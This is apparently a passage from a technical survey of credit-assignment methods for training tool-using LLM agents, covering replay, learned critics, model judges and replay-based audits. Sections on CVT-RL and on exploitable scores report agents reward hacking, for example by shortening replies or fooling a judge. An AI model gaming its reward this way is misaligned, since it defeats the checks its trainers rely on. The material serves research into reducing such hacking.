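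Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PORTool*, apply branching to questions that people asked a virtual assistant about topics such as weather, flights and sport. Some of the answers depend on the current time or place. Each step gets the average advantage of the trajectories that pass through it, plus a second advantage from comparing it with the other actions at the same fork. The score of a step in this second comparison depends on its continuations:

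$$R(s_t) = \max_k\left[\gamma^{T_k-t}R_k + R_{\text{format}}(s_t)\right],$$

where $R_k$ is the outcome of continuation $k$, $T_k$ is its length, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is a small reward or penalty for the format and execution of the calls. If the actions at a fork tie, the method uses the average over continuations instead.

This contrast uses the best continuation rather than expected rewards, so an action that succeeds once in four tries could score higher than one that always succeeds but takes one more step. However, using the average everywhere gave the worst results in Wu and colleagues' tests because it diluted rare successes. With eight trajectories per question, some good actions succeed only once.

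A seven-billion-parameter model reached 52.0 per cent accuracy with PORTool and 46.1 with GRPO, and it made slightly fewer tool calls with PORTool. GRPO with an added format reward reached 47.6, so part of the gain may come from the format reward. A smaller model scored 46.6 per cent with PORTool, 39.1 with GRPO, and 42.8 with GRPO plus the format reward.

*TreeHCA* (2026) describes two other methods, which use the model's uncertainty to choose where to branch instead of picking steps at random. AT²PO ranks possible branching points by the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, with a penalty for branching repeatedly from the same point. AEPO first runs a pilot attempt to decide how to divide new attempts between the start and later steps. Wu and colleagues point out that methods guided by uncertainty can miss decisions that the agent makes confidently but wrongly. For example, an agent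 that always asks about the weather in its home city might never try anything else.

Branching also compares well with separate replays. In Surio and colleagues' experiments with the 3B model, Tree-GRPO scored 40.5 per cent and AT²PO 41.0 per cent while generating as many tokens as GRPO. Both beat ordinary replay, which used 70 per cent more tokens. TWICE scored higher still, but the tree methods were never given the same extra tokens.

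### Forking a software environment

Software repair suits replay because a program can save a codebase and its test environment, then restore both. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, take up to four decisions from each attempt, restore the environment at each one, sample a different action and let the agent finish. The advantage of the original action is

$$\hat A_t = R(\tau)-R(\tilde\tau_t),$$

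where $\tilde\tau_t$ is the attempt with the alternative. Suppose the agent fixes a bug. If the alternative to one of its edits fails the tests, the edit gets +1. If the alternative also passes, the edit gets 0, even though the attempt succeeded. Steps that the program doesn't test get the attempt's reward minus the group average, as in GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

The program gives priority to decisions where the model is uncertain, and it weights file edits more heavily than tests or reading. It excludes the original action from the alternatives, so the credit has the flaw shown in the three-action example. The distortion is greatest when one action dominates, so skipping decisions where the model is nearly certain limits it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective is not an unbiased version of the ordinary objective.

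They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,472 tasks. With replay, it solved 41.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4 per cent for GRPO with the same number of original attempts. Replay increased compute use from 188 to 321 GPU-hours, so they also ran GRPO for the same time on the same hardware. This longer run collected 37,824 attempts instead of 24,000, but GRPO still solved only 36.7 per cent.

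A shorter experiment tested whether the gain came from credit assignment or from training on more solutions. With 48 GPU-hours each, GRPO scored 33.3 per cent, and a version that trained on a branch whenever it beat the original scored 34.4. A version that used the branches only to assign credit scored 36.2, which supports credit assignment as the source of the gain.

The advantage depends on restoration taking little compute. In another set of runs, also with 48 GPU-hours each but only one seed, doubling the compute each replay required lowered the score from 36.2 to 34.8 per cent, and quadrupling it lowered the score to 33.2, just below GRPO's 33.4.

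Li and colleagues first ran each task's known solution three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and discarded tasks whose results varied. This removed 6.8 per cent of candidates from one collection and 9.4 per cent from the other. The filter catches unreliable tests, but passing it doesn't guarantee that every state an agent might create will restore correctly.

### CVT-RL and audited reward hacking

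Better credit might also reduce reward hacking, for example by giving no credit to a search whose result the agent never uses. Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, tested a method called CVT-RL that combines replay with explicit constraints. It estimates a step's contribution by changing the trajectory in one of four ways and letting a frozen copy of the policy finish:

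- delete the step;
- substitute a step with a different meaning;
- replace the evidence;
- alter a tool's output.

Replacing the Lisbon booking with one for Porto tests whether the agent uses the flight record, while deleting the lookup tests whether the agent needed it. Some changes also create situations that would never occur. If the program deletes the lookup but leaves a later sentence about "the Lisbon booking above", the policy must continue from a contradictory history. CVT-RL has a validity gate to reduce the influence of such cases. Without one, a step could seem important only because removing it made the history contradictory.

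CVT-RL completed 78.9 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 75.4 per cent for a baseline with matched information. The tasks covered long-document questions, simulated household and science tasks, and work with web pages and tools. Human auditors estimated that CVT-RL hacked the reward in 4.6 per cent of cases and the baseline in 8.1 per cent. CVT-RL's rate rose to 7.1 per cent when attacks adapted to evade the hacking detector, but this figure isn't comparable with the baseline's 8.1 per cent, which came from a human audit without such attacks.

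This single study supports the claim that the complete method hacked less than one baseline on these tasks, but it doesn't show that counterfactual credit caused the reduction. CVT-RL also constrains tool tampering, unsupported claims and skipped verification during training, and these constraints could reduce hacking on their own. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to keep the constraints the same and change only the credit, then repeat the audit on agents and tasks from another research group.

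The audit result comes from the June 2026 version of the paper. Meng and colleagues later rewrote it as *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, which uses different tasks, renames the method, and no longer reports the audit in its main text. The new version restores the tool state and compares actions available to the agent. It edits the evidence only to evaluate the trained agent.

### Where replay is impossible or unsafe

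A live website may change between two branches. If the original attempt always runs first, the last cheap ticket may be gone by the time the alternative runs, and the worse result will be wrongly attributed to the different action. Saving earlier responses helps when both branches make the same request, but a different action often leads to a request that has no saved response. Running the branches at the same time reduces the problem, unless they compete for the same ticket.

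Some actions have effects that a program can't undo. Restoring the agent's files won't remove a sent email from the recipient's inbox. With paid services, every branch may incur a charge. If an agent books a flight and the program replays four earlier decisions, the traveller could end up with five bookings. Refusing to replay the payment step wouldn't prevent this, because a continuation from any earlier decision can reach that step again.

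People can't return to an earlier state. A customer who has already answered a question will remember it and may be annoyed to hear it again. A simulated customer can restart from the same point, but the accuracy of the credit then depends on how well the simulation matches real customers. Similarly, a test copy of a payment system can lead to the wrong credit if it accepts requests that the real system would reject.

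When a task involves actions like sending messages or spending money, designers should run replays only in an isolated copy of the environment that can't do either for real. If no adequate copy exists, they have to estimate the result of the alternative action without taking it, for example by asking a model to predict it.

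## Learned critics and model judges

A learned critic predicts the value of a step without replaying it. Scoring a step takes one pass of the critic instead of a full continuation of the task, and the critic can score steps that can't be undone, such as making a payment or sending an email. But its predictions may be wrong, and any errors carry over into training.

### Critics that predict the final reward

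In language models, PPO's critic usually makes a prediction at every token. ArCHer, which Zhang credits with pioneering hierarchical multi-turn training in early 2024, uses a critic that scores whole turns instead. At the upper level, the critic takes the history and one complete output and predicts the remaining reward. It learns partly from its own prediction for the next turn, which is called temporal-difference learning. The lower level treats writing each output as a separate short task, and the critic's score for the finished output is the reward for its tokens. The policy gradient then only has to spread credit over the tokens of one turn.

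Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, use temporal differences to train a separate scoring model. This critic also reads the history and the action, and outputs the predicted final reward, $Q_t$. Its training data are ordinary attempts with their outcomes. Without discounting, the change at a turn is $\delta_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1}$, and the target for the prediction is

$$\hat Q_t = Q_{t-1} + \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

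At the last turn, the actual reward replaces the prediction. The table shows the successful attempt at the flight question, with invented predictions and $\lambda = 0.95$, the value that Xi and colleagues used. The last column assumes that one update moves each prediction a tenth of the way to its target.

| Turn | Prediction | Change | Target | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight lookup | 0.40 | | 0.95 | 0.46 |
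| Weather in Lisbon | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Final answer (reward 1) | 0.70 | +0.40 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The lookup's target is 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.95² × 0.40 ≈ 0.95. In an attempt that later asked about London and failed, the same lookup might have a target of 0.03. Over many attempts, the critic's prediction for the lookup settles near the average of these targets, which is what an ordinary agent can expect after the lookup.

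A second term in the loss trains the critic to make the differences between its predictions at consecutive turns accurate too. Xi and colleagues call the prediction "promise" and the difference "progress". Results got worse when they removed the second term.

The critic was mostly used at run time, where it scored several next actions proposed by the agent and the program kept the highest-scoring ones. With a three-billion-parameter model and the widest search, the agent completed 76.0 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 54.5 per cent when it used a critic that learned only from the final reward of each attempt. In a smaller test with PPO on two simulated games, training was also steadier with the new critic than with the alternatives.

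Producing labels by replay took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and gave a worse critic, with 70.5 per cent success. But these labels were crude because a step got 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeded. A step that leads to success one time in ten would therefore get the top label 81 per cent of the time. The comparison is thus only weak evidence about replay with better labels.

### Dividing the reward by predicted progress

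Wang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *SPA-RL*, train a critic to split the final reward among the steps. It reads the history and an action and outputs a contribution $\hat c_t$. Training minimises

$$\Bigl(\sum_t \hat c_t - R\Bigr)^2$$

over a large set of attempts by an agent that has so far only imitated examples. The running total of the contributions is the predicted progress, so each contribution is the difference in progress between one step and the next. If progress on the flight question goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.9 and 1, the three turns contribute 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. PPO then receives $\alpha \hat c_t + \beta g_t$ as the reward for each step, where $g_t$ is a rule-based reward of 1 if the environment could execute the action and 0 if not.

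Matching the total doesn't determine how credit is divided among the steps. Contributions of 0, 0 and 1 also add up to 1. At the last turn, the critic's input includes the whole attempt, so it could predict the outcome there and assign zero to every earlier step without increasing the loss.

On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, a three-billion-parameter model succeeded 73.9 per cent of the time with PPO, 75.4 with ArCHer and 79.1 with SPA-RL, which combines a learned critic's progress predictions with a rule-based reward for executable actions. With either part of SPA-RL alone, the model reached 77.6 per cent. On this benchmark, then, the simple rule did about as well as the learned critic. Using both added 1.5 points, which is two tasks if the test set has 134, as the percentages suggest.

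*T2SPO* (2026) uses a frozen general-purpose regression model instead of training a critic. The model estimates the agent's progress from past successful attempts.

### Critics that know the answer

A critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the agent will never have. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to write a Python function for a simulated colleague. The colleague's first request leaves out many details, and the agent has up to ten rounds to ask about them. The critic is also given the reference code. If that code discards duplicate entries, the critic can rate a question about duplicates as useful long before the hidden tests run.

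This critic is itself a language model, and its score compares the probability it assigns to the agent's output with that from a frozen copy of its starting point:

$$A(h_t,a_t,c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t, a_t^{<l}, c)},$$

where $c$ is the reference code and $L$ the number of tokens in the output. It learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, and training raises the sum of the scores in the better attempt above the sum in the worse one. To train the agent, the program samples 16 possible outputs for a turn and ranks them by the critic's score. It then picks one output from the top half and one from the bottom half, and makes the first more likely relative to the second.

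| Training of an eight-billion-parameter model | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 |
| Preference between whole attempts, no critic | 34.4 |
| Critic without the reference code | 31.2 |
| Critic with the reference code | 40.4 |

Without the reference code, the critic did worse than no critic. It also needs plenty of data. Zhou and colleagues found that, with 3,000 examples, comparing whole attempts still worked better than using the critic.

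*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf language model as a judge instead of training a critic. The judge reads the finished attempt and the correct answer, then marks each search Good or Bad. If an attempt has $n$ good searches, each gets a score of $1/n$ and the bad ones get 0, so an agent can't raise its total by searching more. Each turn's advantage is a quarter of this score plus three quarters of the ordinary GRPO advantage.

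In the flight example, the judge would mark the lookup in attempt 2 Good and the query about London Bad. Both steps previously had an advantage of −0.58. The lookup's advantage becomes 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.58 ≈ −0.18, and the query's becomes −0.43. Training still discourages the good lookup, but less than half as much as the bad query.

A seven-billion-parameter agent trained with a judge of the same size averaged 38.4 per cent exact match on four question-answering datasets. The average was 36.6 when the judge didn't see the correct answer and 35.3 with the outcome reward alone. Part of the gain comes from more stable training, because the outcome-only run collapsed after about 400 steps while the judged run kept improving. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger judge works better. This holds for their three-billion-parameter agent, whose average rose from 34.3 to 36.5, but the seven-billion-parameter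 agent's average fell from 38.4 to 37.7. That agent improved on three datasets but lost 6.4 points on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

### Judging a sensible step by its result

Suppose the booking record is out of date for one traveller in ten. A critic given every traveller's real destination assigns the query about the recorded city a value of 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other. The average is 0.9, which is the query's expected value for an agent that can't tell the cases apart. So giving the critic extra information need not bias the credit, and it helps because the critic doesn't have to infer the hidden state.

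The average is wrong if the judge reviews only failed attempts. Every query based on a stale record then counts as a mistake, and the average omits the nine successes. It is also wrong if the judge compares the agent with someone who already knows the answer. Such a judge may call the flight lookup redundant, and an agent that learns from it will more often guess instead of checking. The second error is harder to notice because the judge's explanation will sound reasonable.

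### Asking the agent's own model again

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's model as its own judge. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action it took. It doesn't generate any alternatives. The score $\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)$ is a per-token average, and dividing it by the mean over the attempt gives a ratio $\rho_t$. The step's value is

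$$Q_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R.$$

Suppose the successful attempt also included a needless lookup of the departure gate, and the four actions have hindsight scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. Dividing each score by the mean, 0.5, gives ratios of 1.2, 0.4, 1.4 and 1.0, with the gate lookup lowest. The program normalises these values within the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. It sets negative corrections in successful attempts to zero, so the gate lookup keeps its ordinary positive advantage, while more useful steps can get a larger one.

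The formula cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones in a failed attempt. $R$ is 0 for the attempt, so every step has a value of 0 whatever its ratio, and the correct flight lookup in attempt 2 gets the same value as the query about London. If every attempt in the group fails, HCAPO adds no signal.

The ratio can also give too much credit to routine actions. The theory behind it compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO uses the average over other actions in place of the probability without that knowledge, so a command that is always probable gets a high ratio even if it contributed nothing. *RELACE* (October 2026) removes this problem by scoring the same action with and without the outcome in the prompt.

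With a seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO achieved success rates of 91.4 per cent on ALFWorld and 73.8 per cent on WebShop, compared with 77.6 and 66.1 per cent for GRPO. GiGPO, which only matches repeated states, had improved on the same GRPO figures by about as much. HCAPO clearly outperformed GiGPO only on ALFWorld, where it reached 96.9 per cent with an optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions.

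### Who is responsible for an error

An error often becomes visible several steps after the agent made it. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants item A and asks to pay only by gift card. The paper's method, ECHO, sorts the agent's steps into four kinds of event. The corrections below use a simplified version of ECHO's rules, in which each broken requirement carries a total penalty of 0.4.

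| Step | Event | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Selects item B | New error | −0.2 |
| Checks the stock of item B | Inherited consequence | 0 |
| Continues with B after a tool result reveals the mismatch | Missed correction | −0.2 |
| Switches to item A | Successful correction | +0.1 |
| Pays by credit card | New error | −0.4 |

The method splits the penalty for the wrong item between the first and third steps so that it doesn't count the same damage twice. The stock check gets no penalty of its own because the agent couldn't yet see that anything was wrong.

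ECHO limits how hindsight affects its judgments of fault. A frozen judge first reads the whole attempt to find possible errors and trace their effects. It then reassesses up to eight actions, seeing only what the agent could see when it took each one, and uses this second reading to decide whether the agent was at fault. Removing this restriction hurt performance more than removing any of the three other components Diao and colleagues tested.

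The credit for repairing an error is a fraction of the penalty for making it, so that the agent can't gain reward by breaking things and fixing them. In the table, the fraction is half. PPO's clipping limits how large it can be, because with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the term for a rewarded step can grow to 1.2 times its size while the term for a penalised step shrinks to 0.8 times. The repair credit must therefore be at most 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, of the penalty. Even then, the guarantee that the agent can't gain this way holds only for a fixed batch with correct labels.

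Training adds these corrections alongside the GRPO advantage, so they still work when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. On the successor to *τ-bench*, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 40.6 per cent with ECHO and about 31.1 with the final reward alone. A much simpler rule, which penalised only the first error in each attempt, scored about 37.8. Most of the gain thus came from locating errors, and ECHO's finer accounting of responsibility added about 2.8 points. The first-error rule did better than ECHO on telecom tasks, and penalising every error did better on airline tasks.

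### Rewards from probability ratios

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method now known as iStar. Like SWEET-RL, it trains a language model on pairs of better and worse attempts and reads the step scores off its probabilities. But this critic doesn't see the answer, and it keeps learning while the agent does. The step reward is

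$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the critic and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that produced the attempt. If the policy gave the London query a probability of 0.20 and the critic gives it 0.10, the reward is $\beta\log 0.5 \approx -0.69\beta$. The program normalises these rewards over all steps in the group and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. Then both models take a training step, and the cycle repeats.

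Liu and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the step rewards preserve the best policies. The proof requires a critic that fits the preferences perfectly. They also show that maximising the step rewards alone simply moves the policy towards the critic,

$$\nabla_\theta J = -\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi),$$

where KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. If the critic prefers a bad action, the policy learns to prefer it too, and only the outcome advantage pulls the other way.

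Because the method needs only a preference between attempts, it also works where no program can check the result. In simulated social conversations, it raised the score for reaching the agent's goal by up to 14 per cent when the model talked to itself and 48 per cent when it talked to GPT-4o. A language model can supply the preferences in such settings, but the method then has the weaknesses of model judges. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* computes a similar ratio between a model after reinforcement learning and its reference version to get step scores without training a critic.

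### The score becomes a target

A learned score gives the agent something new to exploit. The ritual test runs in the software-repair experiment fooled a model judge, and a numerical critic can fail in the same way. Xi and colleagues let a half-billion-parameter agent search for the WebShop actions that a critic of final outcomes scored highest. As the search widened, success fell from 19.5 to 8.0 per cent, and they suggest false positives or reward hacking as possible causes. No training took place, so searching harder for high scores was enough to lower success. With AgentPRM's critic, the same widening raised success from 30.5 to 62.5 per cent, so the quality of the critic matters a great deal.

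Agents can exploit a learned critic in very simple ways. When Zhou and colleagues stopped dividing SWEET-RL's score by the length of the output, the agent wrote shorter and shorter replies until its success rate was 3.6 per cent. They also found that the length and format of a reply easily skewed an untrained judge's assessments.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, use one critic twice, which increases the exposure to its errors. The agent proposes several tool calls, the critic picks the best before any of them runs, and its scores for the chosen calls then become part of the reward. They had good reason to add the selection step, since the model preferred a tool with a lower success rate than an alternative at 49 per cent of the decision points they examined. But picking the highest score also favours overestimates. If eight calls are equally good and the critic's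 errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen call's score will be about 0.14 too high on average, and the policy is then rewarded for that error. A second reward, for matching the task's expected calls, limits the effect of these errors.

Retraining the critic during training, as iStar does, can remove an exploit, but only once the exploit appears in attempts that the outcome check fails. Another defence is to limit what the judge decides. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge only selects which part of an attempt to examine, and fresh continuations in the environment determine the credit. A wrong selection then wastes computation but doesn't directly reward a bad step. For methods without such continuations, Zhang argues that critics, judges and probability ratios are only proxies for credit until someone compares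 them with replay.

### Valuing a state by its worst later step

PURE, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Stop Summation* (2025), keeps the learned step scores and changes how training combines them. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a step onwards. PURE takes the lowest:

$$V_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_T).$$

Suppose a critic gives the three steps of the correct flight attempt 0.9 each, and the steps of the London attempt 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The agent pads the London attempt with five more flight lookups, each of which also scores 0.9.

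| Attempt | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| London | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| London, padded | 6.3 | 0.3 |

With the sum, padding makes the failed attempt worth more than twice as much as the correct one, whereas an extra step can never raise the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues trained three base models on mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed almost immediately when they summed the scores. When they used the minimum score instead, the models performed about as well as models trained on verified answers and needed only about 30 per cent of the steps. Some reward hacking remained, since adding verified rewards for a tenth of the problems reduced it further.

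The method was not tested on tool-using agents and may transfer badly to them. In a mathematical proof, one wrong step usually ruins everything after it. A tool-using agent can recover from a failed call, but the minimum would still lower the value of every step before the failure. An agent could also avoid low scores by taking fewer steps, including fewer checks. The minimum is also sensitive to the critic's mistakes. If the critic wrongly gives a low score to 2 per cent of good steps, a faultless attempt of 60 turns has a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one such error.

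## Testing whether a credit method finds the steps that mattered

Papers on credit assignment often claim both that a method trains better agents and that its scores identify the steps that changed the result. A higher success rate supports only the first claim. To support the second, researchers have to compare the scores with what happens when the agent acts differently, as Surio and colleagues did in their audit of TWICE.

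### How useless scores can raise the success rate

Suppose the agent looks up the flight in half its attempts and guesses the destination in the rest. It succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts with the lookup and 30 per cent without, so half of all attempts succeed, and GRPO gives successful attempts an advantage of +1 and failed ones −1. A made-up credit method multiplies the advantage at each step by a random number between 0 and 2, then triples the result in failed attempts. The random numbers average 1 and contain no information about the steps.

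Let a single parameter, the log-odds of looking up the flight, control the agent's choice. It starts at 0. With a learning rate of 5, one average update has these effects:

| | Plain GRPO | Random scores, failures trebled |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of the lookup | 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 | 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 |
| Average advantage of guessing | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 1.6 |
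| New log-odds of the lookup | 1 | 2 |
| New probability of the lookup (%) | 73 | 88 |
| New success rate (%) | 59 | 65 |

The random method scored six points higher because giving failures more weight doubled the average update. Doubling GRPO's learning rate would have had the same average effect.

Conversely, a method might correctly identify the decision that mattered most, give every other step zero credit, and train a worse agent because the update no longer reinforces the other steps the task needs.

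### An audit by replay

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) compared credit scores with replays of 50 ALFWorld attempts by a seven-billion-parameter model. At each decision, the program restored the environment, took the original action, and continued to the end of the task, repeating this at least three times. It then sampled four different actions from the same model and did the same for each. The reference credit is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives.

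Excluding the 13.1 per cent of the 2,034 decisions where the model did not produce four distinct valid alternatives left 1,768. The reference credit was nonzero at 30.5 per cent of these. A zero is weak evidence that a decision didn't matter, because an action that fails three times out of three could still have a true success rate as high as 63 per cent.

The audit covered three signals: the hindsight ratio from HCAPO, which measures the probability the model assigns to its action when given the outcome; the score of a 72-billion-parameter judge; and the model's confidence in its action. For the ratio and the judge, Haiyue Zhang measured the rank correlation between scores and reference credit within each attempt and took the median over attempts. As a control, Zhang repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled among the steps of each attempt. The table gives 95 per cent intervals in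 brackets.

| Signal | Median rank correlation | Interval for shuffled scores | Agreement on direction of effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight ratio | 0.019 (−0.109 to 0.081) | 0.005 to 0.114 | 50.7 (46.4 to 54.9) |
| Judge | 0.114 (0.027 to 0.168) | −0.049 to 0.117 | 60.4 (52.1 to 68.2) |

Both signals' intervals overlap those of their shuffled controls, so the first analysis concluded that neither ranked steps reliably better than shuffled scores. However, the judge agreed with replay on the direction of an effect more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A later analysis compared each signal with 10,000 shuffles and found a modest positive correlation for the judge (adjusted p = 0.0024) but none for the hindsight ratio (p ≈ 0.31). The judge's gain over the single shuffle in the original analysis was unclear, at +0.026 with an interval from −0.029 to 0.266. That comparison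 is noisier because its result depends partly on which shuffle was drawn. The judge's correlation could come from something simple, such as scoring late steps differently from early ones.

Confidence did no better than chance at finding important decisions. The 13.1 per cent of decisions with the lowest confidence included 11.9 per cent of those with nonzero reference credit.

The hindsight ratio mostly tracked the probability the model already gave the action, with a median rank correlation of 0.75. In one attempt, the agent tried to take the same cloth four times in a row, and the environment returned "Nothing happens." after the first try. The scorer's confidence in three of these repetitions was above 0.9999, but replay gave them credits of +0.33, −0.17 and +0.25. This is consistent with HCAPO's tendency to give routine actions too much credit. In a second model, from the Llama family,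 the ratio again did no better than its shuffled control.

### How reliable is the reference?

Three runs per action are too few for a reliable reference. Haiyue Zhang later replayed 172 of the decisions twice, with 16 new runs per action each time. The original estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the second set of replays. The two 16-run sets correlated at only 0.33 (0.13 to 0.52) with each other, and in the second set only three of the 172 credits were distinguishable from zero. These correlations pool decisions from different attempts, so they can't directly correct the earlier results, which rank steps within an attempt. But they show that a useful signal could have scored near zero in the audit. The link between the hindsight ratio and the action's probability is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the replays.

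Another test used each signal to pick one of four decisions to change in each of 30 failed attempts, rather than to rank every step. For that decision, the program chose the alternative that had worked best in the first set of 16 runs and measured its success in the second set.

| How the decision was chosen | Gain over the original action (points) | Gain over a random decision (points) |
|---|---|---|
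| At random | 3.1 (−1.7 to 11.7) | |
| Lowest confidence | 8.5 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.3 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest hindsight ratio | 8.5 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.3 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest judge score | 5.0 (−0.2 to 13.5) | 3.5 (0.0 to 9.0) |

Changing the action at decisions picked by confidence or the ratio helped. The results don't establish that any signal picked decisions better than chance, though gains of several points remain possible. Confidence and the ratio picked the same decision in 23 of the 30 attempts, so their matching results are not independent.

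The audit applies to one simulated environment and to signals not trained for this purpose. It did not include critics trained on outcomes or GiGPO's comparisons of repeated states.

### Concentrated credit and random targets

A credit method affects both which steps receive reward and how widely the reward is spread. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects with a control that concentrates credit to the same degree but assigns it to random turns.

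They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on retail tasks from the successor to *τ-bench*. The reward was the share of required database changes that an attempt made correctly. Each version of the training made a single policy update, starting from the same model and the same batch of attempts. One version gave every turn the attempt's full advantage, as GRPO does. Another divided the advantage among turns according to how much progress each made in the database, and a third moved those shares to random turns.

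On new tasks, the untrained model made 52.2 per cent of the required changes. After training, the figure was 56.3 per cent with uniform credit, 51.0 with credit on the progress turns and 51.3 with credit on random turns. The random version had four training runs and the others had five. Moving the credit from progress turns to random turns did no detectable harm, although the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −7 to +10 points.

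Zhou and colleagues propose that the explanation is coverage, the share of necessary steps that the verifier can check separately. To exchange an item, the agent must find the customer, retrieve the order and look up the replacement before it changes the database. In 98 per cent of attempts, all the visible progress came from a single turn that wrote to the database, although success required a chain of five to eight calls. Rewarding only the write gives the lookups no credit. In a small artificial task, targeted credit beat uniform credit only when coverage was about 80 per cent. Coverage in the retail tasks was about 15 per cent.

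The retail comparison also changed the total credit, because giving each of eight turns the full advantage assigns eight times as much credit as dividing it among them. A larger experiment on BFCL, with an eight-billion-parameter model and 20 runs, controlled for this difference.

| Turns that receive credit | Number of turns | Success compared with equal shares for all turns (points) |
|---|---|---|
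| The turn with most visible progress | 1 | −4.8 |
| Turns with visible progress | About 3 | −1.7 |
| Random turns | About 3 | −0.3 |
| All tool calls | 5–6 | +1.0 |
| All turns, full advantage each | All | +3.3 |

In every row but the last, the credit for an attempt adds up to the same total. Success rose as the targeted credit covered more of the chain, and crediting random turns worked about as well as crediting the chosen ones. The last row resembles the invented example above. Giving each turn the full advantage adds no information about the steps, but it gives long attempts more total weight, and this improved the result by 3.3 points.

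These results support spreading credit widely when a verifier checks only the final change, but they are weaker evidence that targeting doesn't matter. According to the paper, the lookups were necessary, so a method that credits only the write misses steps that mattered. A fairer test would compare crediting every necessary step with crediting the same number of random turns. Smaller experiments that credited useful lookups found no clear benefit, but Zhou and colleagues treat them as only suggestive because they trained and evaluated the versions separately.

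All the comparisons with real models stop after one update. This keeps the data identical, but the effects might shrink or grow over hundreds of updates, as each agent begins to collect different attempts.

### Denser credit from too few attempts

Credit can also fail because each score rests on too little evidence. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. Eight attempts reach the same state in ALFWorld. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and happens to succeed.

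With rewards of 0 and 1 and no discounting, the mean is 0.875, so each success gets a step advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. Action A averages −0.05 and B gets +0.38, so training favours B based on one attempt. During training, the share of repeated states where the agent had tried at least one action repeatedly, but might have tried others only once, rose from 9 to 28 per cent.

The paper's method, ECPO, makes two corrections. It pulls each action's average return towards the average for the state, and pulls harder when there are few attempts:

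$$\tilde\mu_u = \frac{n_u \bar G_u + \kappa\mu}{n_u+\kappa},$$

where $n_u$ is the number of times the agent took action $u$, $\bar G_u$ is the average return after it, $\mu$ is the average for the state and $\kappa = 2$. It then subtracts $\mu$ and divides by the spread between actions. The other correction multiplies the result by a weight between 0 and 1, which is small when returns vary more among attempts with the same action than between actions.

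| Action | GiGPO, average | ECPO, before weighting | ECPO, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 6 of 7 succeed | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| B, 1 of 1 succeeds | +0.38 | +1.34 | +0.03 |

In this example, only the weighting helps. Pulling B's return towards the average lowers it from 1 to 0.92, but dividing by the small remaining spread makes B's advantage larger than under GiGPO.

Over three training runs, ECPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 87.5 to 92.7 per cent on ALFWorld and from 64.6 to 71.9 per cent on WebShop. A seven-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 on WebShop. On ALFWorld, the smaller model reached 89.8 per cent with the first correction alone and 89.6 per cent with the weighting alone. The first correction therefore helped even though it can magnify the credit of a lucky action. It may have helped for another reason, such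 as giving every use of the same action the same score.

These results support ECPO as a training method, but they don't show that its scores are more accurate. Li and colleagues did not compare the scores with replays, and the main ablation has no shuffled control. The weighting also reduces the total step credit, which could help by itself. Shuffling the weights among states could test this, because their average would stay the same but they would no longer depend on the evidence.

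### What a fair training comparison needs

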